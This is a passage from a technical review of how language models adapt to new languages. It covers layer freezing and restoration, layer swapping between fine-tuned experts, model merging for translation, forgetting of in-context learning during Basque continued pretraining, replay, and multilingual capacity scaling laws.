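| Model | Perplexity | Comprehension (%) |
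|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.19 | 69.9 |
| Joint model | 7.20 | 60.2 |
| Joint model, layers 10–15 restored | 7.55 | 66.1 |
| Family experts | 7.30 | 69.6 |
| Family experts, layers 10–15 restored | 7.62 | 71.2 |
| Family experts, layers 10–15 frozen during training | 7.56 | 71.1 |
| One model averaging the five experts' weights | 9.06 | 71.1 |

Longer training at a higher learning rate could account for the whole difference in comprehension between the joint model and the experts, so the comparison doesn't establish that learning many languages at once does more damage to the middle layers. The joint model's learning rate was two and a half times as high, and its step limit was about three times as high. Its corpus contained 25 billion tokens, five times as many as each expert's, though the step limits and batch sizes imply that it saw about 5 billion of them and each expert saw fewer than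 2 billion.

The joint model had more comprehension to recover than the experts did. Restoring layers 10 to 15 raised its comprehension by 5.9 points and theirs by only 1.6. Even then, the joint model remained below the original. On average, then, the restoration mostly repaired an ability the model already had, which doesn't show that a newly learned ability uses old layers.

Javanese comes closer to showing that. The original model answered 54.2% of the Javanese questions correctly. The ordinary Austronesian expert reached 56.9%, and the expert whose layers 10 to 15 were frozen reached 63.7%, while its perplexity on Javanese text fell from 17.6 to 8.6. The model improved substantially in a language it had handled badly, even though some of its middle layers were unchanged. However, only six layers were frozen, so training could still alter the other 13 in the middle group.

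Experts trained with six layers frozen achieved about nine-tenths of the perplexity improvement of ordinary experts. But freezing layers 5 to 10 gave almost the same perplexity, 7.59, and Ahuja and Blevins did not freeze any of the last layers for comparison. The result may show that no particular set of six layers has to change for a model to learn a language, as long as the other layers can.

They also tried a softer constraint, adding a penalty of λΣ‖θ_l − θ_l⁰‖² to the training objective to discourage the weights in layers 10 to 15 from moving far from their starting values. This gave the highest comprehension score, 71.3%, but the differences among the constrained experts are too small to rank them. Averaging the experts' weights preserved comprehension just as well without selecting any layers, but the averaged model learned much less of the new text. Targeting the middle layers therefore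 gives a better combination of learning and retention.

On translation, the Romance expert scored 54.9 ChrF. Restoring its layers 5 to 10 to their original weights after training raised this to 56.4, but freezing them during training lowered it to 49.5. These layers have the same weights in both models, so the difference must come from the other layers, which trained while layers 5 to 10 were changing in one model and frozen in the other. Ahuja and Blevins suggest that this is why restoring layers after training doesn't reliably show which layers to freeze. For the same reason, restoring a layer doesn't measure what it would have contributed if the rest of the model had been trained around its original weights.

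### Stronger features or new ones?

Layer comparisons don't show whether training strengthened the features in a layer or replaced them. Harrasse and colleagues examined this in their 12-layer multilingual models, which they fine-tuned separately on Arabic, Chinese and German. They continued training the original model's transcoder on the activations of each fine-tuned model, which let them use cosine similarity to compare each feature's direction before and after fine-tuning.

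The late layers changed most, while the features in layer 0 hardly changed. In the last layer, the features that changed most (similarity below 0.5) tended to make words in the fine-tuned language more likely. Their vectors were also longer after fine-tuning, which Harrasse and colleagues interpret as stronger activation. In example prompts, switching on groups of these features could help the model retrieve the right answer. On their account, fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing features and their connections to the shared middle layers, so that the model converts shared concepts into the right language more reliably.

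This would be good evidence for the first of the four outcomes in the table, the same circuit strengthened, but the method is biased toward that conclusion. A transcoder that starts from the old features will tend to represent the new model with those features, even if one trained from scratch would have found others. A feature with a similarity below 0.5 has also turned by more than 60 degrees, so it may have a different function even if its position in the dictionary is the same. The features that changed little are safer examples of reuse than the ones that changed most.

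The models already knew Arabic, Chinese and German, so they had less to learn from fine-tuning than they would with an unfamiliar language. Fine-tuning on German also affected features for Arabic, which suggests that the late layers are not neatly divided by language.

### How much of the middle stays in use

The experiments suggest that a model can learn a language by adapting the layers near its input and output while reusing the middle ones. This describes ordinary training less accurately. When no layers were frozen, training changed the middle layers of gemma-3-4b enough to reduce comprehension, even though versions with part of the middle frozen learned the languages almost as well. The optimiser changes whatever lowers the error on the next token, and nothing in that objective protects circuits that other tasks need.

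The description also fits reading a new language better than writing it. Both Salim and colleagues and *ELO* found that the late layers have to change before a model can produce a new language well. The comparisons of Qwen and Gemma circuits showed that late MLPs also help to choose verb forms, so a language with unfamiliar grammar may need new computation there as well as new vocabulary. This matters most in translation, because the model has to use its early and late layers in one task, and both have to remain compatible with the layers between them.

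It is also unclear where the middle layers begin and end. CogSym trained four layers at each end of a 32-layer model, while Enemray trained ten early and two late layers of a 42-layer model. In gemma-3-4b, the changes that most harmed comprehension were in layers 10 to 15 of 34. None of these boundaries corresponds to a known circuit. A mostly language-neutral layer can still contain a few heads that must change for the model to learn a new language, and freezing or restoring the layer freezes or restores all of its heads.

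## Can layers from a language-adapted model be fitted into another model?

Layer swapping is a stricter test of compatibility than layer reversion, because the replacement layers come from a second model that has had its own further training. Middle layers depend on features being represented along particular directions in the residual stream, and they write their results along directions that the late layers can use. If training on Finnish preserves these directions, middle layers trained on English mathematics should still work between outer layers trained on Finnish.

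A successful swap shows that the formats still match, but it doesn't identify any circuit. A swap can also fail even when the adapted model reuses its old circuits. For example, training on Finnish might rotate the direction that represents a plural subject, with the outer and middle layers adjusting together. The adapted model would still use its old agreement heads, but middle layers from another model would read the plural feature from the wrong direction.

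### How layer swapping works

Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, wanted Llama 3.1 8B to solve mathematical problems in languages for which they had no mathematical training data. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on general instructions in the target language (the language expert) and another on English word problems (the mathematics expert).
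2. Take the first b layers and the last u layers from the language expert.
3. Take the layers between them from the mathematics expert, except for a few transition layers at each join.
4. Give each transition layer the weighted average (α_m θ_m + α_l θ_l)/(α_m + α_l), where θ_m and θ_l are the two experts' weights. Average the embeddings and output head as well.

The combined model receives no further training. This 32-layer model worked best with three to five layers taken from the input end, zero to two from the output end, and up to two transition layers at each join. The idea came from layer reversion, where restoring the first five and last two layers of the mathematics experts to their original weights had left the experts' gains intact, so those layers could be used for something else.

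The transition layers brought no statistically significant benefit over using the mathematics expert's layers at the joins. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the experts had trained too briefly for their representations to diverge, and that longer training would make a transition necessary. The published pseudocode mistakenly joins two conditions with "or" where the description requires "and", so as printed it would never average a transformer layer. If the experimental code had the same error, the comparison could not have found a benefit.

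### Results on multilingual mathematics

MGSM is a set of 250 primary-school problems translated into several languages. Bandarkar and colleagues trained three experts of each kind, which gave nine pairs for each language. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Language | Original model | Language experts | Mathematics experts | Both experts' weights averaged | Layer swap, default | Layer swap, best setting |
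|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 | 23.0 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 40.1 |

Swapping layers helped in Swahili and Telugu, but in Japanese it did worse than the mathematics experts alone. The default swap and the mathematics experts both averaged 32.7 across the four languages, and the best setting averaged 33.7. The abstract's claim of a 10% improvement over the individual experts is hard to reconcile with these averages. In Swahili, fine-tuning one model on both datasets gave 32.1, almost the same as the default swap.

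The English results are better evidence that the layers fit together. The mathematics experts raised English accuracy from 56.0 to 66.2, and the default swaps with Swahili experts still scored 64.7. The middle layers therefore kept most of their new ability even though their input now came from layers trained on Swahili. But MGSM grades only the final number, so it provides little evidence of whether the late layers can write Swahili well.

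### Training layers and then discarding them

Bandarkar and Peng compared swapping layers with methods that train the two sets of layers to work together in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025). They used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Aya Expanse, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and about 80,000 examples per dataset. The table gives MGSM accuracy in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, averaged over the four models.

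| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original models | 19.0 |
| English mathematics only | 19.6 |
| Target language only | 20.3 |
| Both datasets mixed, all weights trained | 20.4 |
| Alternating steps, each dataset training its own part of the model | 21.0 |
| Layer swap, with the parts to be discarded frozen during training | 20.4 |
| Layer swap, with all weights trained | 21.5 |

The differences are small, though Bandarkar and Peng report that the modular methods did significantly better than the others. The best method trained every layer of both experts and then discarded part of each. They had expected alternating steps to work best, because the outer and middle layers can adjust to each other during training.

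Bandarkar and Peng found a similar pattern on English mathematics. Training the whole model and then resetting the parts assigned to language gave 79.8 to 80.0%, while freezing those parts from the start gave 79.4 to 79.8%. They suggest that training the extra weights helps the optimiser find good updates elsewhere, even if the model doesn't need the changes to those weights afterwards. If the middle layers had come to depend heavily on the changes around them, resetting the surrounding parts should have given lower scores than freezing them.

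Bandarkar and Peng cite work on task vectors to explain why the pieces combine so easily. A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. When the weight changes are small, a layer's output may change almost in proportion to them, so separate changes can be added without much interference. This explanation depends on small updates, which Bandarkar and Peng list as a limitation of their work. They also tried continued pretraining with Qwen2.5 in Bengali. The modular methods scored 38.8 to 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for the original model, but the scores were averages of only two runs and the differences were not significant.

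### Merged translation models

Longer training gave very different results in *One Model to Translate Them All?* (Gain, Singh and Ekbal, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-3B separately for translation between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, with one model for each direction. Each model made three passes over 5 to 10 million sentence pairs. They then merged models by adding their task vectors to the original weights:

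θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ α_i(θ_i − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the original model, θ_i the model for language i and α_i its weight in the merger. They also tried three methods that first remove or rescale parts of the changes. The table gives average BLEU scores, including a second experiment with four other languages.

| Translation | Original model | Separate models | Best merged model | One model trained on all four languages |
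|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Indian languages into English | 10.8 | 32.6 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| English into four Indian languages | 2.3 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| English into German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian | 19.4 | 24.8 | 20.9 | 24.8 |

Merging worked moderately well when all the models generated English, but it lost nearly all of their performance when they generated different Indian languages. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because one model trained on all four languages did much better than the merged one.

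This does not directly contradict the layer-swapping results, because a swap keeps most layers whole and takes its language-specific layers from one expert, while a merger combines every layer of every expert. The outer layers of a Hindi expert and a Tamil expert might each work with the same middle layers but fail when averaged together.

### Same neurons, incompatible weights

The failure is more surprising because the translation models use largely the same neurons. Gain and colleagues measured this with neuron usage alignment (NUA). For each model and layer, they recorded the share of tokens on which each MLP neuron's gate was positive, giving a vector u with one activation rate per neuron. The NUA of models A and B is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

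NUA = (u_A · u_B) / (‖u_A‖ ‖u_B‖).

In the middle and upper layers, it was typically above 0.98 between separately fine-tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning changed a shared set of neurons instead of giving each language its own.

NUA measures how often a neuron is active, not what it adds to the residual stream. Suppose one direction in the stream promotes Hindi words and another promotes Tamil words. A neuron's output weights along these directions might be (2, −1) in the Hindi model and (−1, 2) in the Tamil model. If the neuron is active on the same tokens in both models, its activation rate is the same in both. But averaging the two models' output weights for it gives (0.5, 0.5), which favours neither language. This example is consistent with Gurgurov and colleagues' finding that, in later layers, language training changed neurons' output weights much more than their input weights.

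The same problem can arise across many neurons at once if two models represent the same feature in different directions. A layer from one model then cannot correctly process the other's activations, even though both models use the same neurons for the same purpose.

A high NUA is also easy to get, because activation rates are never negative and so their vectors tend to point in similar directions. If the rates in each model had a standard deviation of a fifth of their mean, two models with no match between individual neurons would still score about 0.96. The result is reasonable evidence against a wholesale shift in activity to previously idle neurons, but it doesn't show that the neurons still serve the same functions.

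Gain and colleagues looked for incompatible representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tests whether two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. A value of 1 means the patterns of similarity match. In the middle layers, average CKA between the translation models was at least 0.96. In the last layer, average CKA on the translated text was 0.78 to 0.89 between models translating into English, but only 0.10 to 0.25 between models translating into different Indian languages.

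This supports the view that the models share middle layers and diverge in the late ones, with two reservations. CKA ignores rotations, so two layers with a high score may still be unable to use each other's activations. The low scores also arise partly because a model trained to write Tamil was processing Hindi text that it would never produce. Each model had almost completely lost the ability to translate into the other Indian languages, so the mergers also combined models with strong, conflicting output biases.

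The last layers account for some of the damage from merging. Gain and colleagues took the best merged model for translation from English and replaced its last five layers with those of the appropriate single-language model. This raised the average ChrF score from 23.7 to 36.4, while replacing five random earlier layers raised it only to 25.0. The separate single-language models scored 51.6, so more than half the loss remained, either because the lower layers were also damaged or because the replacement layers did not match the layers below them.

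### Compatibility after small updates

If two experts differ only slightly from the same original model, almost any layer of one should fit into the other. Successful swaps would then show that the updates were small, not that the middle layers have an especially stable format.

The training settings make this a serious possibility. Bandarkar and colleagues used 30,000 to 40,000 examples and learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. The translation models were trained on millions of examples at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, at least 250 times as high. In a control experiment in the follow-up, Bandarkar and Peng trained a model on English mathematics and reset the middle layers instead of the outer ones. The model lost most of its gain but still scored 78.9%, slightly above the original model's 78.4%. The mathematical improvement was in the middle layers, but mixing old and new layers did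 no visible harm in either arrangement.

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) varied the length of training. They fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model, on seven English tasks for up to 2,048 steps and merged the resulting models. The separate models' accuracy rose from 78.2% at step 256 to 81.9% at the end. Over the same period, the merged models' accuracy fell by at least 2.4 percentage points with every merging method except plain averaging, which did worse overall. Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to the models memorising a few difficult examples late in training. They merged weights and did not swap layers, but their result shows that models can become harder to combine as they get better at their own tasks.

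Gain and colleagues interpret their second experiment, with German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, as evidence that merging does less harm when the original model is stronger. But those models also trained on at most 1 million sentence pairs each, a fifth or less of the data used for the Indian languages, and smaller updates could explain the improvement equally well. Even in this experiment, the best merger kept only about 27% of the average gain from fine-tuning.

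Training only a small number of weights does not ensure compatibility either. Gain and colleagues trained separate LoRA corrections for the Indian languages. The separate models performed about as well as the fully trained ones, but merging the corrections reduced BLEU to almost zero. If small updates favour reuse, "small" must therefore refer to how much training changes the model's computation, not just how many weights it trains.

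### A swap after billions of tokens

*ELO* involves more training but is a poor test of reuse. It removed the first and last layers of Llama 3.1 8B, trained them together as a two-layer model on about 2.5 billion tokens, mostly Korean, and put them back. The resulting model scored 4.5 out of 10 on a Korean test, below the original chat model's 6.0. Training the whole model on another 0.3 billion tokens raised the score to 7.8. The initial drop is unsurprising, since the last layer had been trained to take the first layer's output directly as input. The later training may have restored compatibility by changing the middle layers, so the recovery doesn't show that their original format had survived.

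*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) found that transplants failed in a different kind of model, an encoder, which is trained to fill in hidden words. The paper compared two versions of an encoder, only one of which had a period of next-token prediction during continued pretraining. Copying groups of layers from that version, which performed better, into the other recovered at most 35% of the difference, and copying early or late layers made performance worse. Freezing the early layers during next-token training removed much of its benefit, so the changes to those layers mattered but didn't work when moved on their own. The paper attributes the failure to layers having adapted to one another.

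By contrast, Ahuja and Blevins restored all the original middle layers of gemma-3-4b after training on roughly 5 billion tokens, and comprehension improved. This is some evidence that the middle layers' representations keep a stable format during adaptation, but the restored layers had received no new training.

A stronger test would give one copy of a model billions of tokens of Finnish and another a comparable amount of English mathematics, with every layer free to change. It would have to show several things:

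- The combined model works immediately, without further training to repair the joins.
- It solves mathematical problems in Finnish better than either parent, and better than the Finnish model with its original middle layers restored. It also keeps most of the Finnish model's gains in reading and writing.
- Other swaps of the same number of layers fail. Otherwise the models may still be so similar that any layers are interchangeable.
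- Disabling known agreement heads in the transplanted layers damages Finnish agreement, so Finnish doesn't simply bypass them.

If the swap failed, researchers could use only English text to fit a linear map at each point where layers from the two models meet, then test the combined model on Finnish. If this restored performance, it would suggest that language training had changed how the layers represent the information they pass on but left much of their computation usable. If it didn't, the mismatch would have to involve more than a linear change of coordinates shared by English and Finnish.

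## Does training on the new language alone overwrite what was there?

When Issam and colleagues introduced English late, they kept text in the first language in the training data to the end. A developer who wants a Basque model can instead train on Basque alone, without any of the earlier text to keep the existing circuits in place.

Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, compared training on the new language alone with training on a mix in which 20% of the tokens were English. They continued pretraining Llama 2 7B on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, each of which made up at most 0.03% of its original training text, and repeated the Basque experiment with three other models. They had 4.5 to 4.7 billion tokens of text per language. Every run lasted 10,000 steps, so the mixed runs included less of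 the new language.

### A test without words

In-context learning is the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. Exam-style benchmarks usually depend on it, because the prompt includes a few answered questions before the one being scored. A low score on a Basque benchmark can therefore mean that the model has learned little Basque or that it can't use the examples.

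To separate the two, Elhady and colleagues wrote Copain, a set of 1,050 prompts that contain only numbers or single letters. A prompt might give three short lists of numbers, each followed by its largest member, and then a fourth list for which the model has to give the answer. A model that picked a random item from the last list would score about 31%, since five of the seven tasks use lists of three items and two use lists of four. The original Llama 2 7B scored 44.7%, so it was only moderately good at finding the rule.

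| Training of Llama 2 7B | Basque perplexity | Basque questions (%) | Copain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| Basque with English throughout | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Basque with English in the first 1,000 steps | 3.08 | 35.1 | 42.9 |
| Basque only, with weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.9 | 42.7 |
| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0 | 39.6 |

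Both full-training runs produced models that predict Basque about equally well, but only the model trained on both Basque and English became much better at answering questions in Basque. On mathematical problems in Basque, that model scored 9.6%, while the Basque-only model scored 1.9%, slightly below the original model's 2.4%.

The size of the effect varied with the model and language:

| Model and new language | Questions, without English (%) | Questions, with English (%) | Copain, original (%) | Copain, without English (%) | Copain, with English (%) |
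|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 35.2 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 29.4 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 54.8 | 55.8 | 41.3 | 41.2 | 42.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 46.0 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 32.7 | 34.3 | 44.7 | 23.8 | 32.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 26.9 | 30.8 | 44.7 | 27.3 | 30.8 |

Elhady and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 needed English data less because they already predicted Basque fairly well. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two models started with almost the same perplexity and only Gemma lost much in-context learning. Including English in the training data also didn't always preserve in-context learning, since Copain scores in Arabic and Indonesian still fell to about the level of random copying.

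### When the damage appears

In the Basque-only run of Llama 2 7B, the Copain score dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, then slowly recovered to 20%. A score near zero is far below 31%, so the model must have stopped answering with items from the list. When the training data included English, the score fell slightly over the first 2,000 steps and then held steady.

Accuracy on the exam questions rose by 8 percentage points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 in the run with English, but never made a similar jump in the Basque-only run. The probabilities of the answer labels changed earlier. In the Basque-only run, they fell sharply for both right and wrong labels within the first few steps, and the gap between them stayed small.

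Perplexity barely changes when a model loses in-context learning, because it is an average over ordinary text, where few tokens depend on worked examples. Suppose in-context learning matters for one token in 1,000, and losing it cuts the probability of those tokens to a tenth. Perplexity then rises by a factor of 10^(1/1000), or about 0.2%, from 3.35 to 3.36. But in an exam prompt, every answer depends on the examples.

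The mechanism may also be small enough that losing it has little effect elsewhere. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes using activation patching to find the ten attention heads that contribute most to a task given by examples. The sum of those heads' average outputs, called a function vector, represents the task. Elhady and colleagues did not trace such heads, so their scores show that an ability declined but not which components failed.

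### Limiting how far the weights move

When Llama 2 7B was trained without English data, its weights had moved seven times as far from their original values by step 100 as when English was included, and 15 times as far by step 1,000. Elhady and colleagues also report that the first 10 steps without English changed the model more than the whole run with English did. This second finding is hard to believe because the learning rate was still warming up. With Adam, the usual optimiser, each update is about as large as the learning rate. If the rate rose linearly over the first 1,000 steps, a single update at the full rate would be about 18 times as large as the first 10 combined.

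The remedies are better evidence that the early steps matter. Including English text for only the first 1,000 steps worked about as well as including it throughout, for both Llama 2 models in Basque and for the 7B model in Arabic and Indonesian. However, none of the tests measured the models' ability in English, which may have declined after the English text stopped.

The other remedy needs no English. Every η steps, it replaces the weights with an exponential moving average:

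θ_t = 0.92 θ_{t−η} + 0.08 θ′_t,

where θ′_t are the current weights and θ_{t−η} the weights η steps earlier. In Basque, η was 1. As written, the formula then keeps 8% of each update, which is the same as cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. Yet when the researchers trained on Basque alone at 10⁻⁵, perplexity was 8.29 and the Copain score only 29.4%, far worse than with averaging. The code may have done something different from the formula, so it is unclear why averaging worked.

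Training with LoRA preserved most of the model's in-context learning and reached nearly the same perplexity on Basque as full training, but the model hardly improved on Basque questions. This complicates the explanation further, because keeping the old ability is evidently not enough for the model to use it in the new language.

### Erased or out of reach

The Basque-only model recovered some in-context learning without further training on English. Its old mechanism may have become usable again, or the model may have learned a new one from Basque text. Layer reversion can't distinguish between these explanations, because it restored comprehension in gemma-3-4b by putting the old weights back.

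Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how a lost ability can return by itself. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, with answers drawn from different lists. They then trained it on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of the A facts collapsed, partly recovered although A never reappeared, and then slowly declined. The early updates had moved all the old representations in a common direction that favoured the new people's answers. Subtracting the average change in the model's output scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

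They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model. Removing the largest direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts that had seemed lost, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Training on Basque also pushes every prediction towards one set of tokens, so a common shift could explain the sudden collapse on Copain. Applying the same edit to the Basque-only model would test this.

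In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that suppression can turn into real loss. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of mixed English and French, then continued on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French within 100 steps. When they resumed mixed training from step 100, French came back almost immediately. When they resumed it from step 1,000 or later, the model relearned French almost as slowly as one trained only on English. Those 1,000 steps contained about 33 million tokens, or 1% of the original training.

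Experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why a model stops producing old outputs sooner than it loses the representations behind them. Training pushes consistently against outputs that no longer occur in the data, so the time to suppress them is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate. The representations erode through accumulated random changes, which takes time proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression would take 10 times as long and erosion 100 times as long. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their original values delayed the erosion or prevented it.

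These time spans may not apply to a model with billions of parameters, and the small model already knew both languages. But they make it risky to assume an ability that disappeared early in training is still there at the end.

### A forgotten language in speech models

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, used relearning to look for traces of a first language in speech recognition models. They modelled their experiments on children who are adopted abroad and lose their birth language. In one experiment, they trained models on German speech for 8,400 updates, then switched entirely to French. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German transcript fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the audio information was scrambled.

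When the researchers taught the models German again after long training on French, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than models that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had learned English before French. The advantage therefore came mainly from the earlier training on German, not from having learned another language early.

The traces were concentrated in the first four of the 12 layers in the encoder, the part of the network that processes sound. Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of layers between the German–French and French-only models, and exchanging these four reduced the relearning advantage most. They report in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the main text they say only that the exchange removed a significant fraction of it. They also trained parts of the exchanged layers for 2,000 steps to make them work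 with the layers around them.

Faster relearning doesn't require the old circuit to be intact, since useful sound features would also give the model a better starting point. The initial loss may be exaggerated too, because the researchers measured it by connecting the changing encoder to the original German decoder, which would fail even if the encoder had only changed the format of its output.

Results from speech encoders are only suggestive for text models. The early layers of a speech encoder learn to extract sounds from a recording, and a text model has no corresponding stage because it receives tokens. The speech models also switched languages well before they had fully learned the first one. Plantinga and colleagues expect higher-level abilities such as grammar, which are closer to the circuits at issue in language models, to be preserved less well.

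### What replay preserves

Replay means mixing old training data into the new. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests on models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. Replay reduced forgetting, and devoting 25% of each batch to it was a better use of computing power than enlarging the model, but devoting 50% was not. One version also undid 90% of the change in the weights every 500 steps, much like the averaging in the Basque experiment.

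Developers may use more old data than these rates suggest. *EstLLM* (2026) began with a warm-up phase meant to soften the change. Estonian then made up 8.6 billion of 35.7 billion training tokens, alongside English, code and mathematics. The variety of the old data also matters. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that replay covering more facts led to less forgetting at the same ratio.

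Good scores after replay don't show that the old mechanism survived. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found that replay preserved performance on earlier tasks while the networks' representations kept drifting. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, found that image classifiers needed only a little replay to keep old categories distinguishable internally, but much more to keep classifying them correctly. Scores can therefore overstate or understate how much has stayed the same inside the network, though neither study used language models.

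The closest evidence from text models comes from *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), which followed circuits for recalling facts as models learned new ones. More than 60% of the circuits' edges changed, and replaying a fixed share of old examples reactivated components and reduced forgetting. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) examined individual heads after fine-tuning with a method designed to prevent forgetting. Five of the ten most important heads for an in-context task were still in the top ten, and the function vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original. The same check on the Basque models would show whether including English in training preserved the original heads or only the score.

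Including old data in training probably makes reuse more likely by keeping existing circuits working while the model starts to learn the new language. The Basque results fit this, since the two full-training runs predicted Basque equally well but differed in an ability the model had before. However, they don't show that Basque answers pass through the same heads. It is also unclear whether old data matters separately from keeping the update small, because mixing in old data briefly at the start and averaging weights gave much the same benefit. In Llama 2, avoiding large, abrupt changes early in training seems to have mattered most.

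## Does limited capacity push languages into separate machinery?

Spare capacity is the least certain of the five conditions for reuse, because a shortage of capacity might itself make languages share circuits. Most of the evidence comes from studies that add languages to a model of fixed size and measure its performance in each. Performance usually falls once enough languages are added, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

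An early account is *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), which introduced XLM-R, a model that fills in hidden words in 100 languages. Adding languages to the training at first helped those with little text, which benefited from similar languages with more. Beyond a certain number of languages, performance fell in all of them. Enlarging the model let a 30-language version match a 7-language one, but a 100-language version still lagged behind. The paper attributes the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 entries regardless of the number of languages. If the languages shared no entries, each would have an average of about 21,000 in the 7-language model and 1,500 in the 100-language model.

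### A scaling law for adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, expressed the curse as a formula. They trained about 120 models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters (weights) on 12 mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, using equal amounts of web text from each language in a mixture. They added results from models trained on one or two languages, and measured each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The formula is

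L(K, N, D_t) = L_∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D_t^β.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Loss on the language of interest |
| K | Number of languages in the training mixture |
| N | Number of parameters |
| D_t | Training tokens in the language of interest |
| L_∞ | Loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text |
| A, B | Fitted constants that set the size of the two other terms |
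| α, β | How quickly those terms shrink as the model and the text grow |
| φ | How the capacity term grows with the number of languages, fitted at 0.11 |
| ψ | How the data term changes with the number of languages, fitted at −0.04 |

(The name ATLAS strictly belongs to another formula in the paper, which predicts loss from the particular languages in the mixture.)

The middle term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last term is the error from limited text. Because φ is positive, each language needs a larger model as more languages are added. Because ψ is negative, text in the other languages partly makes up for a shortage of text in any one language.

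If a developer quadruples the number of languages, the capacity term grows by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 1.16, and N^α must grow by the same factor to compensate. Longpre and colleagues calculate that the model must be 1.4 times as large, which implies that α is about 0.45, since 1.4^0.45 is 1.16. The data term shrinks by a factor of 4^−0.04, or about 0.95, so each language needs 32% less text. The total amount of text still rises by a factor of 2.74, and training takes about 3.8 times as much computation. For a doubling of languages, *ATLAS*, a summary for general readers by Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), gives factors of 1.18 for model size and 1.66 for total text.

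These exponents give a rough estimate of how much the languages share. If a model divided its parameters equally among K languages that had nothing in common, each language would have N/K parameters. The capacity term would be A K^α / N^α, so φ would equal α, about 0.45, and four times as many languages would need a model four times as large. If the languages shared everything with no loss in performance, φ would be 0. The fitted value of 0.11 is much closer to full sharing than to full separation.

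The ATLAS law assumes equal amounts of text in every language, and the curse of multilinguality can almost disappear when the amounts differ. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 other languages when those languages appeared in their natural proportions, but it rose from 2.675 to 2.707 when smaller languages had a larger share. A sixteenfold increase in K, the number of languages, would enlarge the ATLAS capacity term by 36%, but in natural proportions most of the added languages contribute so little text that the model has little more to learn.

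With 90 billion tokens of text in other languages, Foroutan and colleagues could also add English until it made up 60% of the data, with little effect on the other languages. They conclude that the curse of multilinguality arises when finite capacity meets noisy text from small languages, not from the number of languages as such. When they introduced the languages in stages, each new stage temporarily raised the loss on earlier languages, but the smaller languages ended with about the same loss as when training included every language from the start.

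### Two predictions about scarce capacity

Limited capacity may force languages to share circuits, because one agreement circuit takes up less room than two. If so, small models with many languages should share the most, while larger ones could have room for separate circuits. One proposal of this kind is that BLOOM's neurons become shared during training because its capacity is limited.

Interference between languages leads to the opposite prediction. If Finnish examples push a neuron's weights one way and Japanese examples push them another, training settles on a compromise that suits neither language. Moving one language's work to other neurons would then reduce the loss. Such conflicts should be most common in small models with many languages, so those models would benefit most from separating them. Larger models could share more between languages because they have enough room to keep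 conflicting features apart.

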